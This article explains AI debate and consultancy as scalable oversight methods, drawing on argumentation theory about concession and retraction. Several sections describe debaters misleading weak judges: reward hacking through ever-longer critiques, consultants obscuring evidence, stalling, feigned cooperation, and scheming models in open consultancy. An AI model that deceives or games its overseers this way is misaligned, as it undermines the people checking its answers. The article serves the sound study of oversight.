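# Concession, Agreement and Cooperation Between AI Debaters Under Human Oversight

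## How AI debate and consultancy work

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems with more knowledge than the people who oversee them. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. In most experiments, each debater defends its answer to the end, even if its own assessment of that answer changes. Other versions let a debater concede a point or switch sides, and some let both debaters report that they cannot settle the question. Whether these options help the judge depends on how the contest between debaters helps the judge.

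Researchers took up debate because of a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. That works while the raters can tell good answers from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that once raters can't, training produces models that sound truthful but may not be. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who doesn't understand the science can't tell whether the report is correct, and so needs an AI's help to grade it. Methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable system are called scalable oversight.

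### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic version:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss.

"AI safety via debate" suggests this instruction for the judge in step 4: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." During training, a model would play this game against copies of itself and earn reward for winning. After training, a user could ask the model a question and take its opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

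The reward can simply be each debater's share of the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. They asked a weaker judge model for its verdict eight times. If six verdicts favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

Programs are also good subjects for debate. Suppose a short sorting program takes the first item of a list, puts smaller items in one pile and larger ones in another, sorts each pile by the same method and joins the pieces. Alice says the program is correct. Bob says it fails on lists with repeated values because it loses any second copy of the first item, turning 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Alice points to the line that fills the second pile and says it collects equal items along with the larger ones. The judge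 now has to check only one comparison in one line, which is much easier than deciding whether the program works on every possible list.

### Why honesty might win

The case for debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, they hoped, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy alone. The sorting dispute shows why someone might believe the claim. If the program does lose repeated values, Alice has to defend a false statement about all lists, which Bob can refute with a single list. If the program is sound, Bob has to invent a failure, which Alice can refute by tracing his example line by line.

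But the tracing has to persuade the judge, and judges have weaknesses. In early training runs by Kenton and colleagues, Bob's critiques grew longer until he was winning on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. A word limit fixed this. With limits in place, debate training reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on held-out problems, against 72.6% for a model trained alone to satisfy the same judge, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. So whether the claim about lying holds depends on the judge and the rules, and Irving and colleagues called it an empirical matter.

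They also argued that debates can be short. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one path down it, with each side choosing the branch that does the most damage to the other's case. The debate ends when one agent believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

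An agent that changes its answer during the debate should also lose. If Alice drops Alaska and says Hawaii instead, she should lose because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admitted that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they argue, but they were interested in the end of training, when both agents already use the best arguments available and have nothing left to learn from each other.

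At that end point they could prove something, at least in an idealised form. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class computer scientists call P. If a powerful model hands H a piece of evidence x to check, H can settle the questions in NP, those whose solutions are easy to verify once someone has found them. Now add an opponent. Alice offers x, Bob replies with y, and Alice's claim stands if she has some x that survives every possible y:

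∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each additional round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a dispute over a long calculation. Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only adds and subtracts.

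This result assumes that the debaters always choose the best move and that the judge makes no mistake at the last step. Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy and did not expect trainable models to reach all of PSPACE. Conceding also makes no difference under these assumptions, because Bob has no winning reply when Alice's count is right. In practice, debaters start out mistaken and learn during the debate, and a judge may not notice that Bob has run out of good replies.

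### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a version of debate without an opponent, to test whether the opponent matters. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. Experimenters randomly assign the answer, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time and argues just as hard either way. In the sorting case, Bob doesn't take part, and Alice defends the program whether or not it works.

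Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person also has to rate what one unreliable expert says. Forcing the consultant to lie half the time makes explicit a dishonesty that might otherwise go unnoticed. It also makes consultancy comparable to debate, because the judge starts with two equally likely answers in both. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to everyday use, where a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

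Consultancy only loosely resembles using a chatbot, since a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time and a decent chatbot is wrong less often. A judge who believes every consultant will score exactly 50%, which is easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made this point about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and called consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. Open consultancy avoids the problem by letting the model choose which answer to argue for. Comparing debate with the same judge answering alone is an even stricter test.

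### A judge who cannot see and a judge who cannot follow

A judge may be weaker than the debaters because it lacks information or because it lacks ability. A skilled programmer who sees only the lines of the sorting program that Alice and Bob quote lacks information, while someone who sees the whole program but can't read code lacks ability. Most of the encouraging early evidence concerns judges that lack information, and such results don't necessarily apply to judges that lack ability.

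That evidence comes largely from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories. The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (April 2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people 90 seconds with a story and found that those who also saw written arguments for both answers did no better than those who saw only a few well-chosen excerpts. In October, the group tested whether arguments would help if they engaged with each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% without them.

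Michael and colleagues then hid the story completely from the judges, allowed as many rounds as the judge wanted, and recruited debaters from New York University's debate team. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. About half of the errors in consultancy came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, and a more skilful consultant would presumably obscure it better. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the difference in accuracy disappeared.

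Debate's advantage over consultancy returned with better AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that human judges who hadn't read the story were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For model judges the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. Selecting for more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while selecting for more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, which is the pattern one would want from a method meant for increasingly strong models. However, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge accepted the consultant's answer too readily, around 90% of the time. The talk adds that a later study with a better calibrated judge still found that accuracy rose with the debaters' skill.

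In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only on tasks where the experimenters had hidden a text from the judge. When the judge could see everything, the advantage was small or absent.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Alice and Bob's dispute. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, another model, the critic, assessed it, and a weaker judge that could see the full problem decided whether it was correct. Debate improved on consultancy for three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling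 right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the first condition makes sense, because Bob would have little to offer if he were no better than the judge at spotting bugs.

### Judges with opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which people already have views, unlike questions about an unfamiliar story. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease after hearing from GPT-4o. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. When judges started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of them were still right at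 the end. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges, but too small among skeptics to rule out chance. Model judges given the background and beliefs of particular people were 78.5% accurate, better than the human judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), the largest recent study, is less encouraging about model judges. It covers 507 human participants and more than 40 experiments with models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about technologies such as bioprinting and nuclear fusion. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

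Results for model judges varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, but chance could explain the drop. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge doesn't have, and the model judges had probably met these facts in training. If so, the human half of the study resembles the hidden-story experiments more than it seems to, and there is still less evidence that debate helps judges who lack ability rather than information. For human judges, the comparison with consultancy is at least consistent. In all four studies that compared the two methods using successful debaters, people judging debates were about nine or ten percentage points more accurate than people judging consultancies.

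Debaters in the October study were instructed that they were "not allowed to concede or abandon" their assigned statement, and that they had to keep to a general line of argument even where it conflicted with what they knew. Carro and colleagues added the second rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and say the same thing in different words. One debater therefore had to deny that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and to argue as though nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. It claimed that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," although Concorde began commercial service in 1976.

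Such a rule makes sense in an experiment that needs two sides to every question, but the sorting dispute shows its drawback. Suppose Bob runs his own example, 3, 1, 3, through the program and sees both 3s come out. He tries other lists with repeated values, reads the code again, and finds that Alice is right. A zero-sum reward encourages him to look for another objection or make this one confusing, because he loses if he agrees with her. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was still zero-sum. The judge can't read the code well enough to be sure who is right, so knowing what Bob found would help a good deal. Should Bob keep arguing, concede, change sides, or say how confident he is in each of his points?

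## Concession in persuasion dialogues and inquiry dialogues

Argumentation theorists were working on Bob's problem long before anyone proposed debates between AI systems. They held that whether he should concede depends on what kind of conversation he is having. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six kinds by how the conversation starts, what each party wants, and the conversation's overall purpose.

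| Type | Starting situation | Aim of each party | Aim of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | The parties hold conflicting views | Persuade the other party | Resolve the conflict by argument |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Find a proof or destroy one | Growth of knowledge and agreement |
| Negotiation | The parties' interests conflict | Get the best terms for oneself | Make a deal |
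| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Obtain it or pass it on | Spread knowledge |
| Deliberation | Someone has to act | Influence the decision | Decide what to do |
| Quarrel, or eristic dialogue | The parties are hostile | Hit out at the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | Reach some accommodation, at least for now |

Walton treats these types as normative models, which describe how each kind of conversation should go. A real conversation may not match any of them exactly.

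In a persuasion dialogue, the parties start with a disagreement and finish when they share a view. One side may hold the opposite view or only have doubts, so Bob can take part without claiming that the program is broken. Each party wants to persuade the other, but Walton argues in *Informal Logic* that they are also obliged to cooperate. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance* ranks the parties' own goals below the one they share. If Alice's arguments are good enough, Bob should let them persuade him.

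An inquiry starts with a question that nobody in the conversation can answer, and the parties look for evidence that would prove or disprove a hypothesis. Nobody has a side to defend, so someone who finds a flaw in their own proof has made progress. Bob's discovery that the program keeps both 3s would weaken his case in a persuasion dialogue, but in an inquiry it would be a useful result.

### Commitment stores

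Charles Hamblin, the philosopher whose work of 1970 and 1971 began the modern study of dialogue rules, gave each party a commitment store, a running public record of what that party has asserted or conceded. This record may not match what the party believes. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) gives the example of a defendant who maintains his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty.

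Four moves appear in most systems of this kind, with much the same effects:

- **Assert:** the speaker claims something, which enters the speaker's store.
- **Challenge:** the speaker asks for reasons. Neither store changes.
- **Concede:** the speaker accepts something the other party has said, which enters the speaker's store.
- **Retract:** the speaker withdraws a commitment, which leaves the speaker's store.

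When a party supports a claim with an argument, the argument's premises enter that party's store too.

Asserting and conceding both add a statement to the speaker's commitment store, but Walton and Krabbe attached a burden of proof only to assertions. Someone who asserts a statement has to defend it if challenged, while someone who concedes it only agrees not to dispute it. Without this difference, a party that conceded a point would have to defend it on the opponent's behalf.

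Once a party concedes a statement, the other side can use it as a premise. In Walton and Krabbe's system for ordinary persuasion, a party may not challenge a statement in its own commitment store. If a party's commitments together imply something the opponent has asserted, that party must either concede the assertion or retract one of the commitments that imply it.

Suppose Alice concedes that the first pile in the sorting program takes only items smaller than the first item, then carelessly concedes that the second pile takes only larger ones. Neither pile would then take another item equal to the first item. Alice has to accept that the program loses repeated values or take back one of her concessions, even though Bob has proved neither premise.

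Some rules count silence as agreement. In a system Jim Mackenzie published in 1979, a claim commits the listener as well as the speaker until the listener challenges it. Bob would have to object promptly to each of Alice's claims or be bound by it.

### When to retract

Bob could never hold Alice to her concessions if she could retract them freely, but under a ban on retraction, one careless concession would decide the dispute. In *The problem of retraction in critical discussion*, Krabbe describes a solution in which the rules for retracting vary with the type of dialogue and the type of commitment.

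Persuasion dialogues need fairly permissive rules on retraction, because the parties are trying to change each other's minds, and a party that changes its mind must be able to withdraw what it said before. But a party can also retract to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. In an example from Prakken, one player's concessions come to imply the other's main claim, and the first player withdraws an earlier concession to avoid accepting that claim.

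Walton describes inquiry as cumulative: the parties accept a statement only once they have established it, and then build on it without retracting it. Retracting an early result would undermine every later result that depends on it, so they try to avoid retractions by being strict about what they accept. In persuasion, a premise only has to be acceptable to the other party. This is a much lower standard, so some retractions should be expected.

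Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst in Amsterdam, has a concluding rule under which a party whose defence of a standpoint fails must retract the standpoint. If the defence succeeds, the other party must withdraw its doubts. Under the theory, a failed defence doesn't prove the opposite standpoint. If Bob can't support his claim that the program loses repeated values, he has to drop it, but the program might still crash on an empty list.

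The rule assumes that the parties can tell when a defence has failed. Formal systems try to spell this out.

### A persuasion system

*Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) sets out a system in which one party, the proponent, defends a claim and the other, the opponent, disputes it. Every move after the first replies to an earlier move by the other party, either attacking it with a challenge or counterargument or surrendering to it with a concession or retraction. A player can return to an earlier point and try a different reply, or postpone a reply, but can't take back a surrender, so a player who has conceded a premise can't challenge it later.

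Persuasion dialogues traditionally end when the opponent concedes the main claim or the proponent retracts it. Prakken expected this to be rare, because a player can usually find another argument, and a player who wants to stall can challenge every new premise. He therefore added a way to tell who is ahead at any moment. An attack stands unless the other side has answered it with an attack that itself stands, and surrendering to an attack leaves it standing. The proponent is ahead as long as no attack on the opening claim stands.

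Suppose Bob opens the sorting dispute by claiming that the program loses repeated values (*lost*). His reasons are that the first pile takes only smaller items (*smaller*) and the second only larger ones (*larger*). In fact, the second pile also takes equal items.

| Move | Alice's store | Bob's store | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bob claims *lost* | empty | *lost* | Bob |
| 2. Alice asks why | empty | *lost* | Alice |
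| 3. Bob argues for *lost* from *smaller* and *larger* | empty | *lost*, *smaller*, *larger* | Bob |
| 4. Alice concedes *smaller* | *smaller* | *lost*, *smaller*, *larger* | Bob |
| 5. Alice asks why he believes *larger* | *smaller* | *lost*, *smaller*, *larger* | Alice |
| 6. Bob rereads the line and retracts *larger* | *smaller* | *lost*, *smaller* | Alice |
| 7. Bob retracts *lost*, and the dialogue ends | *smaller* | *smaller* | Alice wins |

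Alice's concession at move 4 doesn't stop her from taking the lead at move 5, and it reduces the dispute to one line of the program. She wins without asserting anything, which is enough to make Bob drop his claim but doesn't establish that the program is correct. If Alice had opened by claiming that the program was correct, she would have had to defend that claim, and the dialogue could have ended with Bob conceding it.

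Bob might also have stalled at move 6 by inventing another reason for *larger*. Alice would then have had to challenge that reason too, and Prakken's rules set no limit on how often this can happen.

Prakken investigated whether the player who is ahead has the better case, judged by what follows logically from the arguments the players have defended. The player who is ahead may not have the better case if the players miss an argument. For example, a premise of Alice's and a premise of Bob's might together support an objection that neither of them thinks of. Prakken's results therefore depend on the players making every such argument. The proofs about AI debate depend on a similar assumption, that the debaters play optimally.

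### An inquiry system

Black and Hunter designed the system in *An Inquiry Dialogue System* with medicine in mind, where people with different knowledge often have to reach a decision together. A party can open a dialogue on a topic, assert an argument, or move to close the dialogue, but cannot challenge, concede or retract. Asserting an argument permanently adds its premises to the speaker's commitment store. The dialogue ends only when both parties move to close it, one after the other, so neither can end it while the other still has something to add.

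The arguments form a tree. The root is the first argument for the topic, its children are the arguments that defeat it, their children are the arguments that defeat those, and so on. Each belief has a preference level, with 1 for the most trusted, and an argument is only as trustworthy as its least trusted premise. An argument defeats another that it conflicts with if it is at least as trustworthy as the part it attacks. If the root is undefeated at the end, the topic is warranted.

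In the sorting case, Bob read the second line in a hurry, so he believes *larger* only at level 3. Alice read it carefully and believes at level 1 that the second pile also takes equal items (*equal*). They hold all their other beliefs at level 1.

| Move | Alice's store | Bob's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bob opens an inquiry into *lost* | empty | empty |
| 2. Alice closes, having no argument for *lost* | empty | empty |
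| 3. Bob argues for *lost* from *smaller* and *larger* | empty | *smaller*, *larger*, "if both, then *lost*" |
| 4. Alice argues from *equal* that *larger* is false | *equal*, "if *equal*, then not *larger*" | *smaller*, *larger*, "if both, then *lost*" |
| 5. Bob closes | as after move 4 | as after move 4 |
| 6. Alice closes, and the dialogue ends | as after move 4 | as after move 4 |

Black and Hunter's full strategy would also have the parties open smaller inquiries into individual rules, which wouldn't change the result here.

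The inquiry produces no warrant for *lost*, although Bob never withdraws anything. His mistake is still in his store, and he may still believe it. Alice's argument defeats his because her evidence is better, whether or not he admits it. Black and Hunter depart from Walton's cumulative ideal by letting the parties assert things they haven't established. They do this because they treat all knowledge as open to defeat and rely on counterarguments to deal with errors.

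They proved that such a dialogue always reaches the conclusion that a single agent would reach if it had both parties' beliefs. The proof requires each party to make every relevant argument it can and to use only its own beliefs and whatever the other has put on record. Those conditions may be reasonable for a cooperative hospital team, but debaters competing for a reward have a motive to break both.

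### Persuading an opponent and persuading a judge

Prakken's 2006 review distinguishes pure persuasion, in which the parties' own commitments determine the outcome, from conflict resolution, in which someone else may determine it. AI debate is conflict resolution in this sense, as is a criminal trial, where the court can convict a defendant who maintains his innocence throughout.

In pure persuasion, Alice can't win unless Bob concedes, so his concession completes the task. In AI debate, a judge decides the winner, so Alice can win without a concession and Bob can win even when he is wrong. The scoring that Kenton and colleagues used rewards Bob for every verdict he wins, and he can expect no reward if he concedes. He therefore does better by arguing on than by admitting he is wrong, even if he has only a small chance of confusing the judge.

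However, the difference is smaller than it appears. Prakken points out that persuasion between two parties is also zero-sum, and that under the traditional ending a player can avoid losing by never giving in. Walton and Krabbe's system declares no winner if the turns run out before anyone gives in. A player who cared only about the result would therefore hold out in a persuasion dialogue too. People presumably concede in such dialogues because they accept something like Walton's duty to cooperate or the pragma-dialectical rule. A model trained on a zero-sum reward has no comparable reason to concede unless its designers also reward it for conceding.

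Prakken's running score would remove some of the incentive to refuse to concede. In the dispute above, Bob falls behind at move 5 because he hasn't answered Alice's challenge, and he stays behind whether or not he admits that he can't. If a judge scored debates this way, Bob would gain nothing by refusing to concede, but he could still gain by answering with a bad argument that the judge mistook for a good one.

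AI debate also has something in common with a quarrel, in which each party wants to win in the eyes of onlookers. An earlier list of eight dialogue types by Walton included debate, a contest for verbal victory in which each side tries to impress an audience. Carro and colleagues' debaters, whose instructions forbade them to concede, fit that description well. The judge is supposed to make up for this by working out the truth from the arguments of two parties who are only trying to win.

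A judge can still use concessions to narrow a dispute. In Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game, a model of civil pleading from the 1990s, two parties exchange claims before a trial. Whatever one party concedes goes into a shared background, and the game produces a list of the issues left for the court. If Alice and Bob did the same, her concession about the first pile would let the judge look only at the second. Bob could also make such concessions without giving up his answer.

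Persuading an opponent and persuading an audience may also take different skills. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 political debates under Prakken's rules between 13 students and nine AI systems. The systems were built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, all older models now. A debater won when the opponent conceded the debater's opening claim or retracted their own. Debates that went on too long counted as draws. The team then asked 3,234 people to compare short excerpts and say which speaker was more persuasive.

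The readers ranked all nine AI systems above every student, but students took five of the top ten places under the formal rules, including first. The readers ranked that first-placed student only fifteenth. Their favourite, a version of GPT-4o with several sub-agents and a searchable database, came thirteenth under the formal rules. The two rankings put 38% of pairs of debaters in opposite orders, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings.

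Robinson and colleagues interpret the formal ranking as a measure of logical strength, which is questionable. Each model decided for itself whether it had conceded, so its rank could depend on how readily it conceded rather than how well it argued. The team didn't test whether the difference between the rankings could be due to chance. The readers often disagreed with each other, and many wouldn't have known how the debate ended because they saw only four turns at a time. The comparison would be more informative if a neutral adjudicator decided when a defence had failed.

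### Changing the type of dialogue midway

Conversations often change type. People planning what to do may start arguing about the likely effects of a plan, then return to planning once they have settled the disagreement. Walton and Krabbe accepted such shifts when both parties agree to them and the shifts serve the original purpose. They objected to shifts that one party imposes or conceals.

Black and Hunter's system makes shifts between dialogues easy to see. To start a new dialogue inside the current one, a party must make a move that states the new dialogue's type and topic, and the parties must close the inner dialogue before they can close the outer one. Both examples in their system are inquiries, but they designed the framework to allow other types.

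After rereading the second line, Bob could use a move like this by proposing that he and Alice stop competing and look together for any list that breaks the program. If they are free to change their aims, the dispute can become an inquiry. In an AI debate with a zero-sum reward, however, Bob still gains from anything that makes the judge doubt Alice, so his seemingly helpful suggestions may be meant to undermine her. Chen and colleagues liken competitive debate between models to persuasion and collaborative debate to inquiry, but a debater can be instructed to inquire and still be rewarded for quarrelling. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, a 2026 paper, sums up eristic dialogue as "winning at all costs", and a party with that aim has good reason to present itself as an inquirer.

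An observer can detect some of this from the record. Black and Hunter's protocol refers only to public information, so anyone can check whether a move was legal. Stalling is visible too, as when one party answers every reason with another "why?". But a careful inquirer also asks a lot of questions, so an observer can infer little about motive from a long run of challenges. As remedies for stalling, Prakken mentions declaring some facts beyond dispute at the start, or letting a third party shift the burden of proof to the challenger.

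Silence is harder to interpret. If Alice knows that the program crashes on an empty list and says nothing, the record looks the same as if she had never noticed. In Black and Hunter's system, honesty comes from the strategy, which depends on each party's private beliefs. An observer can't check those beliefs from the moves alone.

With AI debaters, an overseer could at least question a copy of the model before assigning it a side. If Bob's copy says that the second pile keeps equal items and Bob later asserts that it doesn't, the overseer has good reason to suspect that he is arguing to win. The test would miss a model that hid what it knew both times, and it could lead the overseer to wrongly suspect a model that made a mistake the second time.

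## Letting debaters choose which answer to defend

An overseer who questions a copy of Bob before giving him a side will sometimes learn that he is about to argue for something he thinks is false. The overseer could instead let Bob defend what he believes, as in the original 2018 proposal for debate. Irving and colleagues let each player state any answer, noted that the two answers "may be the same", and counted it as a strength that "no one is forced to lie." A game with a designated liar would train that player to deceive, and its designers would first have to define what counts as fooling the judge.

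The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. Both players could see an image of a handwritten digit, which was hidden from the judge, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. The judge, a program trained to recognise digits from six random pixels, was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In debates where both players had to name their digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its lie during the debate and won if the judge made any mistake.

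Irving and colleagues fixed the roles because they wanted to know whether honesty is the best strategy, which they could establish by showing that an honest player beats every liar. They also recommended assigning sides to human debaters at random, because both might otherwise choose to be honest simply because they prefer to be.

### What assignment buys and what it costs

Most later experiments with language models kept assigned sides. Assigning sides guarantees that someone will attack every answer, and it lets the experimenter decide how often the judge hears a case for a wrong one. That control matters because models are usually right on questions with known answers. When Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer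 more than 90% of the time. Fewer than ten in a hundred such problems would therefore test whether a judge can catch a mistake. A judge who believed everything would provide no oversight but still score above 90%, higher than most real oversight methods score with a weak judge.

Assigning answers also forces models to argue for false ones, which they may do badly. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues warned that their debaters' training in honesty might hamper whichever one had the wrong answer. If so, part of the correct side's advantage in these experiments comes from that training, and it would shrink against a model more willing to lie. Assigned errors may also be too easy to catch, because a model told to defend a wrong answer does so on easy and hard questions alike, while its own mistakes are mostly on hard ones. Kenton and colleagues thought this was the likely reason judges caught a consultant's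 wrong answer less often when the consultant had chosen it.

Assigning sides also makes consultancy easy to beat. According to Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, showing that debate beats this version of consultancy amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

Some models don't keep to the side they are assigned. In a set of 50 debates between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both debaters sometimes changed their answers midway, occasionally to one that wasn't among the options. A debater with the wrong answer would admit its mistake and suggest that the two work out the right one together. Claude once added a note to the human evaluator saying that it had been instructed to hold its position, but that a mathematician has to admit when an argument is wrong. The most notable cases came from questions on algebra, college mathematics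 and physics, for which the prompts had described the debaters as experts in the subject. These are anecdotes about old models, but they fit the worry that models trained to be truthful will drift towards a shared position.

### Open debate and open consultancy

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues restored the choice for one of the two debaters. In open debate, this debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it prefers, and the other has to oppose it. They compared this with open consultancy, where nobody opposes the model's choice. For both, they reused existing debates and consultancies with assigned sides, selecting the cases in which a model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked the question directly. The "choice" was therefore the model's best guess at the truth, made without considering what would persuade the judge.

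Gemini 1.5 Pro, which served as both debater and consultant, chose the correct answer on 88% of the questions about a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. Judges believed an open consultant, which picks the answer it defends, about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

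That trade is worth making only if the model is wrong often enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones after a consultancy, but accepts 80% and rejects 50% after a debate. Debate then makes the judge ten points less accurate when the model is right and thirty points more accurate when it is wrong, so it raises overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Gemini was wrong less often than that on most tasks, and open consultancy did produce more accurate verdicts on the hidden-text questions. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

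However, overall accuracy is a poor guide for training. If a judge approves whatever the model already believes, training will reinforce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore gave more weight to how often judges caught wrong answers, and by that measure open debate was clearly better.

### The case for trusting the model's choice

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the model choose which side to argue for and rewarding it during training for how convincing the judge finds its argument. After training, the user takes the side the model picks as the answer, without consulting the judge. Roger intended this to work even with a scheming model, one that cooperates only to pursue other aims.

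Let *c* be how convincing the judge finds the best case for the correct answer, and *i* how convincing the judge finds the best case for the incorrect one. A model that maximizes reward and has accurate estimates of both will defend the correct answer whenever *c* > *i*. Ordinary consultancy, which assigns the answer at random, also needs *c* > *i* to do better than chance. If *i* is larger, a scheming model that chooses its answer can be wrong every time, whereas random assignment is right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

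Open consultancy can even beat debate if judges are erratic. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any single argument is mostly random. In a debate between a true argument and a false one, the judge picks the true one barely more than half the time. A consultant that has learned over many rounds that true answers earn slightly more reward on average will choose the true answer every time.

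A free choice also lets the model investigate before committing to an answer. If Alice has to argue that a statement is true, and only a long calculation can show whether it is, she has little reason to do a calculation that may prove her wrong. If she can choose afterwards, her best plan is to do the calculation and defend the result. In the sorting dispute, she would run the program on some awkward lists before deciding whether to vouch for it.

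Two people who had worked on debate replied to Roger's post. One pointed out that training by debate would also let a model choose which answer to defend, because it would learn to open with the one most likely to win. The even split between right and wrong answers was meant only for measuring how much a judge learns. Roger accepted the point about training.

The other reply disputed the assumption that *c* exceeds *i* when the judge hears only one side. Its writer could produce a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it, whichever it was. Seeing both would expose the bad one. The example of the erratic judge leaves out this effect, because its arguments are equally convincing alone and side by side. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable models, but thought that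 only experiments could show when the interaction between arguments starts to matter.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues devised a way to measure what is in dispute here, the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and *p*(false) is the equivalent for the false answer. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. A positive score means that a model choosing which answer to defend gets more reward by choosing the true one. A judge who believes everything would believe either model with probability 1, so the score is zero and the model gets no extra reward for choosing the true answer.

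In consultancy, the two probabilities come from separate conversations and can both be high, as with the square root of 3. In a debate between identical models that speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever of them is truthful, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. The score then depends only on the judge's accuracy.

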